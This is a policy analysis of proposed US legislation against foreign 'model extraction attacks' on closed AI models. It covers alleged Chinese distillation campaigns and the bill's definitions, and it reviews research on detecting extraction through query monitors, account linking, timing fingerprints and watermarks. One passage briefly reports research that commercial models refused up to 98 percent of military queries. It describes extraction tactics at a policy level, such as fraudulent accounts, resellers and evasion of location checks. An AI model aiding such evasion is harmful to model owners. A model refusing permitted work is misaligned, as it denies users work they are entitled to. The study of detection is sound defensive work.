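The double-standard charge has some basis. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to an article on K3 in Fortune (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the comparison overlooks permission, since Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use and Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. The ministry's examples show that distillation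 is normal, which the American companies accept, but they do not rebut the allegations of false accounts and stolen payment cards.

Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

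The companies have mostly kept silent. None of the six in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters about the published papers. Nobody has publicly offered an innocent explanation for the traffic that Anthropic described, though silence isn't an admission.

### Russia

There is very little public evidence of Russian firms copying American models. The agencies limited their advisory to companies based in China, and all seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report are Chinese. That report also describes two cases with a Russian connection, but neither involved a Russian company training a model on Claude's replies. In one, an espionage case, a hacking group that Anthropic linked to the Russian state used Claude to attack Ukrainian and European targets (CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian,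 Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also covered it). In the other, DeepSeek sent Claude requests from someone who was working with data from a Russian defense agency and who presumably thought DeepSeek's own model was answering. The bill seems to include Russia more as a precaution, or because export-control laws usually do, than in response to known cases.

### How much did copying help?

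An American official told Reuters that the U.S. government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The September advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the named companies build their models. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation.

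Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. That is close to Toner's view that distillation helped but was probably not the main cause. All three Reuters sources were anonymous, and each side had an obvious reason to favor its answer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

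The volume of copied text doesn't show how much the copying helped either. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain about 150 billion tokens, a small share of the trillions used in the first stage of training a leading model, when it learns language and general knowledge. But developers use far less text in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, and the quality of that text matters more. Anthropic said its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and similar skills with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no measurements.

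Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation is becoming "less and less impactful over time". Lambert argued that more of the progress comes from reinforcement learning as Chinese models approach the best American ones. Lambert also argued that if training on a strong model's answers were enough, other developers could easily catch up with K3 or Zhipu's GLM by distilling them, and that they have not. K3 was only days old at the time, but GLM models had been available for longer, which gives the argument some support.

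Lambert's test works best for detecting simple imitation of answers. The campaigns that Anthropic described also supplied material for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Alibaba used it to help build training environments. The benefits of such help are harder to trace than copied answers, and Lambert's test would miss them.

A proper estimate of how much distillation helped would require training the same model twice, with and without the American material, and comparing the results. The Chinese laboratories could do that, but they have no reason to publish the results. Until someone publishes such a comparison, calling distillation "the main reason" is a judgment by officials who may have seen classified evidence. The public record supports only the weaker claim that distillation gave several Chinese companies useful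 help.

Distillation may also help less in the long run. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned in their own paper that relying heavily on it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). If the Ministry of Commerce is right that some Chinese models now lead in areas such as front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see), copied answers alone probably don't explain their lead.

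## What conduct would count as a model extraction attack?

Most of the campaigns that Anthropic and the security agencies described would count as model extraction attacks under H.R. 8283, but some much milder conduct would also count. For example, a French company that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained a small model on an American model's answers could qualify if the owner's terms specifically forbade such training.

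The definitions are in section 3 of the bill. The June version for the defense bill, posted by the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats them and changes only the department, from State to Commerce.

The bill has a close counterpart in the Senate, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it on August 5 with one other Republican and two Democrats. GovInfo, the government's online document archive, lists it as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. The BLADE Act would make the penalties mandatory unless the President waived them. Most of its definitions match those in Huizenga's House bill, and several of the differences fix weaknesses in the House text.

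### The elements of an attack

An attack has to involve the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed-source AI model's capabilities. The extraction must also have a particular purpose, which is to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". Finally, it has to happen in at least one of these ways:

- Evasion: the user gets around the owner's access controls (technical, contractual or other), identity checks or geographic restrictions.
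- False credentials: the user works through fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- Breach of terms: the user violates terms, set by the owner or an authorized provider, that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

The purpose requirement excludes a lot of misuse. Someone in Shanghai who pretends to be in Los Angeles so that ChatGPT will polish a cover letter has evaded a geographic restriction but hasn't built a model, and neither has a criminal who gets Claude to write malware. The government could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries.

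The bill sets no minimum number of queries, however. The new model doesn't have to be powerful, compete with the original or threaten anyone's security. A developer who trained a spam filter on 500 of a model's answers would meet the definition if the terms prohibited training any other model on them.

Only some breaches of the owner's terms count as an attack. A customer who pays late, or who posts test results that the contract says to keep private, has not carried one out. The bill also excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, training that the owner has expressly authorized, and training "within a permitted exception". It doesn't specify who must have permitted the exception, but it is probably the owner, for instance through a research program with looser rules. A company accused of an attack might argue that the phrase also covers exceptions in the law, such as fair use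 in copyright, a reading that would make the exclusion much wider.

The definition also contains a drafting mistake. It begins with "unauthorized extracting" and then lists the ways "such querying" can qualify, without having mentioned querying. This is harmless for ordinary distillation, which extracts a model's capabilities by querying it. The mistake matters when someone gets the capabilities another way, such as by stealing the weights or buying saved answers. "Extracting" could cover those methods, but "such querying" suggests that only prompts count. Huizenga's June version repeats the phrase, while the U.S. Senate bill replaces it with "such extraction".

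### Which models the bill protects

To count as closed-source, an AI model must have private weights, and its owner must set its terms and control its interface. The model would remain closed-source after a leak, because the test is whether the owner "willingly" shared the information. It would also remain closed-source if the owner authorized a cloud company to host it.

The definition describes a model that outsiders can access through an interface. It may not cover an unreleased model that only a company's staff can use, even though that model's weights could be the most valuable thing the company has.

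The owner is whoever holds enough rights over the model to decide who may use it. These can be intellectual property rights, contractual rights or both. Johnson noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that who owns the data in AI systems is a fraught question. The bill avoids this question because an owner needs rights over the model and doesn't have to prove that anyone owns the model's answers.

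The owner must also be a "United States person", so a closed model that a French company owns and sells from its own website gets no protection. An American cloud company that ran the same model under license might count as the owner of that deployment, because the definition covers rights over "any version, instance, or deployment", including rights obtained by license.

The House bill uses "United States person" to define both owners and foreigners, but doesn't define the phrase itself. The BLADE Act defines it to cover citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States.

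### Which foreign parties it could reach

The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. Commerce could add others, such as Iran and North Korea, from Country Group D:5, the export rules' list of countries under American arms embargoes. It would have to designate each one through the bill's assessments and publish a notice. The bill uses the list as it stood on January 1, 2026, so Commerce could not add countries that were not on it then, such as France and Singapore.

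A foreign party can become an entity of concern because of where it is, who controls it or what it does. The first group covers anyone in a country of concern and any company that is headquartered there or whose ultimate parent is. The second covers anyone operating under the direction of such a company. The third covers any foreign party, wherever it is, that "is conducting or attempting to conduct" a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model.

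Nearly everyone in China counts as an "entity of concern" because of location alone, but the bill penalizes only those the government identifies as attackers or as suppliers of accounts.

The bill calls those suppliers fraudulent account network providers. They are foreign entities that knowingly and intentionally create, obtain, maintain, sell, broker or otherwise provide accounts. The accounts must give entities of concern access to closed models that the owner's location rules would otherwise block. The definition does not require distillation, so a shop that sells ChatGPT accounts to students in Shanghai would fit it even if the students used them only for help with homework.

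A service that creates or transmits location information so that people in China or Russia can reach the internet to express themselves freely does not become an account provider "on the basis of this activity alone". This exception would most obviously cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. A VPN company that also sold Claude accounts would lose the protection.

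The bill treats account sellers outside China inconsistently. Its first assessment covers only providers that are entities of concern. Suppose a seller in Vietnam supplied accounts to a Beijing laboratory but wasn't owned or directed by anyone in China. Selling accounts isn't itself an extraction attack, so the seller might not be an entity of concern. The later, routine assessments cover providers that facilitate attacks, without repeating that restriction.

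*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests using the words "entities of concern" in the Entity List provision as well, for consistency. But that could put the Vietnamese seller beyond the reach of that penalty too. The gap is worth closing because Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes proxy accounts and other access facilitators as central to the copying campaigns and says some of the networks are probably outside China.

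### How the definitions work in practice

A Beijing laboratory might buy several hundred Claude accounts from a reseller who opened them with American phone numbers and other people's payment cards, then collect worked solutions to coding problems and train its own model on them. This is the easy case, and the one the sponsors describe. The laboratory has evaded a location restriction, used false credentials and broken Anthropic's terms, and any one of these would be enough to make collecting the solutions a model extraction attack. The reseller, if foreign, is a fraudulent account network provider.

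Now suppose the laboratory's parent company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary is an entity of concern because its ultimate parent is in China. Whether it has carried out an attack depends on the rules of the American company it buys from. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a subsidiary that hid its ownership to get access to Claude and trained a model on the replies would have evaded a restriction and misrepresented itself. If another developer accepted such customers and had no rule against training on outputs, the same conduct would be lawful business.

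A French start-up with no connection to China could carry out a model extraction attack under the bill. For example, a start-up that builds software for translating contracts might pay for an American model with the company card, train its own model on 20,000 of the answers, and describe the method on its blog. If the American company's terms specifically forbid this training, the breach makes it an attack even without fraud or evasion, and carrying out the attack makes the start-up an entity of concern.

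The bill covers attackers from any foreign country, not only China and Russia, the two named in Bloomberg's first report. Its definition of an entity of concern includes any foreign party that carries out an attack, though it may not cover those that have stopped. The sponsors' statements are about China, and nothing suggests that they want to punish French start-ups, but the definition would let the government punish any that carry out attacks.

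Because the conduct test is in the present tense, a French company that had stopped the conduct before the government assessed it could argue that it was no longer an entity of concern. That argument would not help a Chinese company, because its location would be enough to make it an entity of concern.

A Chinese academic who stays within the owner's terms has not carried out an attack, even if the research involves training a model on thousands of answers. The academic is still an entity of concern, but only because of location. This protection is limited, because a researcher in Beijing cannot comply with the terms of a company that doesn't serve China. For Claude, the researcher would need Anthropic's express permission. The bill has no exception for small or openly published experiments, so whether the Shanghai Jiao Tong project with OpenAI's o1 counts as an attack would depend on how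 the researchers got access and which terms applied.

An American firm that did what the start-up in Lyon did would not face the bill's penalties. Its conduct would meet the definition of an attack, which doesn't mention the attacker's nationality, but the penalties apply only to foreign parties. The model's owner could still sue the firm for breach of contract.

The House text defines an entity of concern as "any foreign person or entity", and a very literal reader might take "foreign" to modify only "person". American companies would then be entities of concern whenever they broke a rival's terms. Huizenga probably did not mean this, since the bill's title refers to "foreign adversaries". The BLADE Act removes the ambiguity by referring only to foreign persons and defining a person as an individual or an entity. But under its definition of a United States person, a Chinese laboratory's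 subsidiary in Delaware would count as American, and the government could act only against the foreign companies behind it.

Buying transcripts, as Anthropic said SenseTime did, is harder to classify because the buyer sends no queries. If a laboratory commissioned a broker to collect particular answers through false accounts, the government could reasonably treat the laboratory and the broker as carrying out one attack together. The bill's public list covers those who "directed" attacks as well as those who conducted them.

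The case is much weaker if the broker only bought old conversations from ordinary customers. Those customers did not write their prompts to train a model, and the laboratory that later trained on the answers never agreed to the owner's terms. The broker probably isn't an account provider either, because it sells text rather than access. The BLADE Act's phrase "such extraction" makes it easier to argue that training on bought transcripts can itself be an attack, but the government would still have to show evasion, false credentials or a breach.

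Stealing weights by hacking is the least certain case. It is the only method that takes the whole model, but a bill against "AI model theft" may not cover it. The bill's opening section lists weights among the things attackers take, but its definition requires "querying", and a hacker who copies a file from a company's servers sends the model no prompts. The Senate wording would fit better, since a hacker plainly gets around technical access controls. Even then, the thief must mean to replicate, develop, train or improve "another" model, and someone who runs the stolen file unchanged could argue that there is only one model. Hacking is already a crime, so it would remain illegal even if the bill did not cover it.

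The definition also doesn't cover building on a model that was itself made by extraction. If a Chinese company distills Claude and releases the result as an open-weight model, other developers can build on that release without querying Claude. Just Security cites research arguing that extracted capabilities spread through the Chinese AI industry in this way, and that penalties on particular companies cannot easily reach them. American firms that build on Chinese open-weight models, such as Anysphere, also fall outside the definition, however the Chinese developers made those models.

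### Should private contracts decide?

The start-up in Lyon illustrates the main objection to the definition, which is that it is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. Maldonado raises this objection in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, but still wants Congress to pass the bill. Terms of service are private contracts that differ from company to company, change often, and may prohibit conduct that poses little or no security risk. Maldonado concludes that federal sanctions "should not hinge on violating a company's terms of service".

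The objection is a good one, because an American company could extend the reach of a sanctions law by editing its terms of service. Suppose the terms allow customers to train models on outputs until Monday and forbid it from Tuesday. A Korean customer who carried on as before would then count as an attacker. The company would also have a commercial reason to write the prohibition broadly, since the law would then threaten its foreign rivals with sanctions as well as lawsuits.

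Libraries and researchers have a related complaint about copyright. Hansen, Xu and Samberg (2025) wrote in *Contractual Override* that licenses and terms of service often purport to override exceptions that Congress put in the Copyright Act for users, and that American law has no clear provisions to prevent this. The comparison is imperfect because Congress has never granted a specific right to train on a chatbot's answers, so a contract that forbids it takes less away. The bill would also expose a foreign developer that broke an AI company's terms to possible US government sanctions, whereas a library that breaks a database license usually faces action only from the publisher.

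IAPS has proposed an amendment that would treat every entity identified under the bill as having engaged in activity connected to "the significant theft of trade secrets", so that sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law become available. Without a narrower definition of an attack, the amendment would put the start-up in Lyon, which bought its answers at the listed price, in the same category as a company that steals blueprints.

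Still, it is hard to do without contracts, because permission is often all that separates legitimate distillation from an attack, and the model's owner is the natural party to give it. The text also limits its reach by requiring a specific prohibition on using outputs for other models and by excluding anyone who complies. CBO expects few penalties, which is reassuring about how officials would probably use the law but does not limit what the law would let them do.

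Deleting the breach-of-terms route would still leave contracts in the definition. Evasion includes getting around "contractual" access controls, which presumably include a clause that bars Chinese-owned customers. The AI company also decides which countries it will serve.

### What a fraud-based test would change

Maldonado would define the prohibited conduct as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. Every case would then require fraud, which is now only one of several possible routes to an attack, along with some evidence of scale or method.

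| Case | H.R. 8283 | Maldonado's test |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing laboratory using resold accounts | Attack | Attack |
| Chinese-owned Singapore company that hides its ownership | Attack | Attack, if the extraction is systematic |
| The same company using its real name but breaking a ban on training | Attack | Not an attack |
| French start-up openly breaking the same ban | Attack | Not an attack |
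| Chinese academic within the terms | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| American firm openly breaking the ban | Attack, but no penalty under the bill | Not an attack |
| Laboratory buying transcripts from a broker | Unclear | Depends on how the broker got them |
| Theft of weights by hacking | Probably not an attack | Probably not an attack |

The narrower test rightly exempts the start-up in Lyon, but it also exempts the Singapore company that breaks the ban under its real name. That company could send millions of questions to an American model, train its Chinese parent's next system on the answers, and face only a claim for breach of contract.

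If Congress required fraud, the amount of copying the test missed would depend on whom American companies agree to serve. A Chinese laboratory generally has to disguise itself to use Claude, so most of the traffic in Anthropic's September report would probably still qualify. A company with looser access rules would get less protection. Laboratories would also have a reason to avoid fraud, perhaps by paying a foreign partner to open accounts honestly and collect the answers. The House text covers that arrangement because breaching the company's terms is enough, even without fraud.

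In the same article, Maldonado describes the problem more broadly, as fraudulent accounts, "deliberate evasion of access controls" and industrial-scale extraction for strategic competitors. A test that accepted deliberate evasion as an alternative to fraud would catch more of the disguised access that a strict reading of "account fraud" might miss. Congress could also keep breach of terms as a ground for companies tied to a country of concern and apply the fraud-or-evasion test to everyone else. That rule would still cover the Singapore company but not the start-up in Lyon.

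### Research and open-source work

Maldonado also asks for explicit safe harbors, which would declare open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing lawful. The bill is already limited to closed models, but Maldonado worries that political pressure can push a law beyond its original targets.

*The distillation panic*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar argument about the wider push against distillation. It acknowledges that no bill will literally ban open models, but argues that legal gray areas and paperwork could drive out small open-source contributors. It says the likely losers are Western academics and smaller companies that build models for specialized uses.

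Academics at American universities are mostly outside the bill's penalties because they are not foreign parties. A researcher in Toronto or Berlin is a foreign party, and could become an entity of concern by training a small model on an American model's answers in breach of the owner's terms. A developer who downloads a public collection of chatbot answers is probably safe under the House text because they have not queried the model. Their position is a little less certain under the Senate's wording.

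Security testers have a stronger claim to protection than either. Testing whether a model resists extraction requires trying to extract something, and a convincing test may involve training a small replica on the results. A foreign tester who did this to warn the owner would still satisfy the purpose requirement, which covers building another model for any reason. If the terms forbade the test, only the owner's permission would protect the tester, and some owners may not want outsiders looking for weaknesses.

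According to IAPS, the White House recognized in its April memo that distillation has a legitimate role in AI development, including for open-weight models. The bill is less explicit about legitimate uses, and its exclusion protects them only when the owner of the model being distilled allows it.

Maldonado also raises the US government's own work. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Defense Department calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 percent of operationally relevant military queries, and argues that such refusals create pressure to train around the restrictions. The department isn't a foreign party, so the bill could not penalize it. Maldonado wants Congress to state that distilling a model the government has lawfully bought or licensed is different from fraudulent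 extraction, and wants the executive branch to explain how its practice meets the standard it would apply to others.

A research safe harbor would need limits, because Chinese universities and companies sometimes do this work together, as Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan did. If a university affiliation were enough to qualify, a company could have a university collect the answers. Congress could protect published research below a set number of queries, as long as nobody used the results in a commercial model. That would cover the researcher in Berlin and most security tests, but it would also allow some small Chinese experiments that the bill's current text might treat as attacks.

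## How could the government tell an attack from ordinary use?

Officials would have to combine several kinds of evidence, because almost every sign of extraction also appears in ordinary business or research. The strongest cases would link suspicious requests to false identities, shared payment details and a known AI developer. H.R. 8283 lists signs that officials may rely on, but it doesn't say how certain they must be before they call a company an attacker.

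Two technical questions need different evidence: whether a stream of requests to an American model was extraction, and whether a foreign developer trained its finished model on the American model's answers. The bill's definition of an attack depends on the requests, so a laboratory that collected a million answers through false accounts to train a model would have carried out an attack even if it then abandoned the project. Commerce therefore wouldn't have to test a finished model, though a positive result would strengthen its case.

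### The four grounds for inferring purpose

Officials cannot tell from a prompt alone why someone sent it, but the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives lets them infer the purpose from "the totality of circumstances." It gives four examples: the volume and pattern of the queries, their concentration on specific capabilities, the coordinated use of multiple accounts, and a match with the development timeline of another AI model.

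Volume and pattern matter because a distiller needs many similar answers. Anthropic said that one data-analyst prompt might look harmless on its own, but the prompt looked suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. However, a retailer that runs two million customer reviews through one template also produces huge, repetitive traffic.

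Concentration on one capability is a clue because a developer that wants a better coding model will mostly ask about code, but a software company will too. Academic benchmarking is even harder to tell from an attack, since researchers put a fixed set of hard questions to a model and save every answer. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor that looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar questions. When Khilar simulated harmless groups of three or ten accounts working through GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, the groups set off the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

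Coordinated accounts are better evidence of an attack, because few ordinary customers need hundreds of them. But smaller groups of accounts often act alike for ordinary reasons. A company may divide one job among several accounts, and a whole class of students can ask about the same problems on the same evening because their homework is due.

The development timeline is the weakest of the four grounds on its own. It can support other evidence, as when Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product roadmap. But AI developers also have an innocent reason to query rivals' models just before a launch, because they publish comparisons. And a company that releases a model every few months always has one in development, so almost any traffic it sends will coincide with work on a new model.

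The four grounds help officials prove only the user's purpose. Officials would still have to show that the user evaded a restriction, used false credentials or broke a specific ban on training. That requirement helps separate attackers from ordinary users, because a retailer classifying two million reviews has no reason to open 500 accounts with strangers' payment cards.

### Testing the traffic

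Investigators can start by linking accounts. Accounts that share a payment card probably have the same payer, and accounts created on one device probably have the same operator. Anthropic said DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Network addresses are weaker evidence, since everyone in an office or on the same VPN may appear to share one.

Companies also use classifiers, programs that score accounts or prompts by how closely they resemble known extraction. Some obvious measures do not distinguish attackers from ordinary users. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a simulation in which a distillation account held about four sessions a day and an innocent heavy user about five, and their prompts looked equally safe. The clearest difference was that the distillation account sent 95% of its traffic through the API, compared with 25%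 for the heavy user. That difference would not help much with business customers, who may use only the API.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests batches of 1,500 queries instead of single prompts. The detector converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning, then measures how far the whole batch differs from past innocent traffic. Across 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of innocent batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. When attack queries made up only 5% of a batch, it caught 59%. Six older methods, adapted to the same task, wrongly flagged between 7% and 17% of innocent batches.

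The 0.3% figure is probably too low for a real service. Khilar ran the same kind of test on real chat logs, in which people's interests shift from week to week. Khilar set the test to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it raised them in 11.6%.

Khilar's own monitor did better. On 17 weeks of logs not used to design it, it caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier trials, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. The test conditions also favored the monitor, because the campaign's accounts made up 14–50% of those it watched. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that reliably caught campaigns without too many false alarms.

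A short list of correctly identified accounts is still useful, because investigators can use it to find others. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and recovered 96–100% of the campaign by comparing their questions with everyone else's. That result assumed the investigator knew the campaign's size, which a real investigator might not.

The timing of requests can also add accounts to the list. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts and use the next account in turn for each request, the accounts will be active in a regular rotation, whatever the prompts are about. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, planted simulated campaigns among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in the logs of a public AI service. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the timing method ranked the remaining accounts by how likely they were to belong to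 it. For several common ways of distributing requests among accounts, the method scored 0.94 or higher within 20 minutes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every campaign account ranked above every outsider.

One of the planted groups was a legitimate company that divided its work among ten accounts, and timing linked those accounts just as well. The real logs contained similarly ambiguous groups. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to the same model. In another, 16 accounts each sent exactly 273 requests, every account to a different model, as a benchmark test might. Khilar could not tell who ran either group and concluded that timing shows "that accounts share machinery, not why".

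### Why a small error rate can mislead

Extraction is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an American company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are used for extraction. Its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 990 extraction accounts and 9,999 ordinary ones, so only about 9% of the flags will be right.

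The assumed error rate is realistic. Khilar's timing study quotes an AI provider that put its false-positive rate below 0.1%. Officials who receive such a figure should ask whether it is a percentage of innocent accounts, which gives the result above, or of flagged accounts, which would mean that nearly every flag was right.

Investigators could keep only the flagged accounts that share a payment method or device with several others. If 90% of the flagged extracting accounts do but only 1% of the flagged innocent ones do, about 90% of the remaining flags will be right. The 1% figure may be too low, because the detector's false alarms will include many companies running large automated jobs, and such companies often have linked accounts. If 20% of the flagged innocent accounts are linked in this way, the proportion of correct flags falls to 31%.

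| Evidence | Extracting accounts remaining | Innocent accounts remaining | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Detector and links that 1% of the innocent accounts share | 891 | 100 | 90% |
| Detector and links that 20% of the innocent accounts share | 891 | 2,000 | 31% |
| The previous row, and a false identity | 713 | 20 | 97% |

The last row assumes that investigators find false identities behind 80% of the extracting accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. It shows why the kind of evidence matters more than the amount. A second classifier that reads the same prompts will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, whereas a stolen payment card is evidence that doesn't depend on the prompts.

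The government would not publish a list of 10,989 accounts, because most innocent account holders have no connection to an AI developer and officials could rule them out quickly. A foreign company that builds AI models and also uses American ones heavily for honest purposes is at greater risk of being wrongly listed, because it would match many of the same criteria as an attacker.

Little public information exists about how often companies make such mistakes. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, which shows that wrongful bans happen. But those figures cover every kind of violation, and many banned users never appeal, so the figures don't give an error rate for distillation.

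### Testing a finished model

A watermark is the most direct way to connect a finished model with its teacher. The teacher's owner uses a secret key to slightly bias the model's word choices, in a pattern that readers don't notice. A student model that trains on enough of this text learns a faint version of the pattern.

In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta trained 1,200 student models on a watermarked teacher's solutions to math problems. They checked whether each student's answers matched the real watermark key better than 999 decoy keys. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students for the type of watermark that was easiest to trace and 45% for the hardest. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%.

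These results are impressive, but the largest student model had only 8.2 billion parameters, while Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion. Detection also fell to chance when a tenth or less of the training examples carried the watermark. The signal mostly appeared in the subject that the student had learned from the teacher. When Chang and colleagues questioned student models that had learned math about code or general topics, they found almost nothing, so a negative result in one subject doesn't rule out copying in another.

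Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text to meet European rules on labeling AI content, not to catch distillers. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched on or after August 2, 2026 have watermarks from the start, and the company has been adding them to older models. Most of the traffic in Anthropic's September report dates from May to July, so many of Claude's answers in that traffic may carry no watermark.

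Anthropic also warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" about where a text came from, since people use Claude to proofread and translate their own writing. Marked text will spread across the internet, where any developer may collect it by accident. In Meta's tests, however, models trained on a small share of marked text showed no detectable trace of it. If real models behave the same way, a strong signal would be hard to explain by accidental collection.

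Without a watermark, investigators have to look for a resemblance between the suspected copy (the "student") and the model it may have learned from (the "teacher"). In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small model, each on the outputs of one of five teachers, and then tried to work out which teacher each version had learned from. Comparing how similar the texts were worked little better than chance, scoring about 0.52 where 0.5 is chance. Using grammatical patterns, such as the order in which certain kinds of words tend to appear, they identified the right teacher 51–71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

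This is difficult partly because unrelated models often give the same answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how often unrelated control models match the suspected parent, and counts only agreement beyond that level as evidence. The method is for models built directly from another model's weights, but a test for distillation needs the same precaution.

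*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. The researchers, one of whom worked at OpenAI, measured which candidate teacher's answers had become more probable in the newer version, where the teacher is the model whose output was used for training. The test worked very well when they knew the teacher was among the candidates. It identified DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for all seven real models that developers had openly trained on R1's output.

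The government would need to know whether any of the candidates was the teacher, which is harder to determine. Rawat and colleagues were right in 92.9% of 28 tests on the seven real models, but only after tuning the method on other models that R1 had taught. In laboratory tests with a teacher that was new to the method, accuracy fell to 60.5%. When the true teacher was removed from the candidates in those tests, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. With a cutoff chosen on laboratory models, the method was right about real models 53.6% of the time, little better than chance.

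The same researchers found a behavioral fingerprint, a habit that a student model copies from the teacher model whose answers it was trained on. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual typographic characters more often than other models do, and four student models trained on o1's answers picked up the habit. Three of nine comparison models also showed it, though less strongly, and the researchers treat it as a cue rather than proof.

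Rawat and colleagues' main test needed reasoning text. When they hid R1's reasoning and compared only its final answers, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. American companies usually withhold their models' full reasoning, so outsiders often could not run this test, though the companies themselves could. The researchers also tested only models with a single teacher, while a commercial developer may use several that have learned from one another. A Chinese model could resemble Claude because its developer trained it on another Chinese model that had copied Claude.

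The most useful test might be to check whether the suspect model had trained on the questions sent by the suspicious accounts, which the American company could supply. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.855 for this kind of check on one dataset, where 1 would be perfect. That is too error-prone for a single question, but combining results from many questions can be more reliable. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) found that individual examples barely distinguished distilled models from independent ones, but combining the examples perfectly separated 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones. The combined score could not by itself guarantee a low false-positive rate, so investigators would still need to test it on models known to be innocent.

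### From accounts to a company

Establishing that certain accounts were extracting from a model doesn't show which company was behind them. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure, and technical details of the requests that it matched to named staff. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services.

Resellers make attribution much harder. One network that Anthropic described ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking the accounts would identify the network, which the bill would treat as an account provider, but it would not show which requests came from a laboratory. To accuse the laboratory, officials would need evidence from the requests themselves, such as prompts that mention its unreleased software.

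Linking requests to an employee doesn't prove that the company was behind them, since a researcher might open a false account for a private project. A few thousand requests from one person would be weak evidence against the employer. Millions of requests over several weeks, including instructions for the company's own training system, would be hard to explain as a private project.

### Who holds the evidence

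American AI companies hold the prompts, payment records, network data and any watermark keys, and they compete with the firms they would be accusing. Under the bill, they can choose whether to share this information. Maldonado warns that the government would probably name attackers based on company disclosures, not independently verified evidence.

A company could present accurate evidence selectively, reporting a foreign rival but overlooking a valued customer who behaves similarly. It may also have other motives for disclosing an attack. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have made its February disclosure partly to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

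Commerce could guard against this by asking companies for their original records as well as their conclusions. It could also test each company's detector on a mix of known extraction and honest heavy use. Matching evidence from two rival American companies would help too, as long as neither had tipped off the other. Maldonado wants NIST and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop standards for detecting extraction and tracing it to its source.

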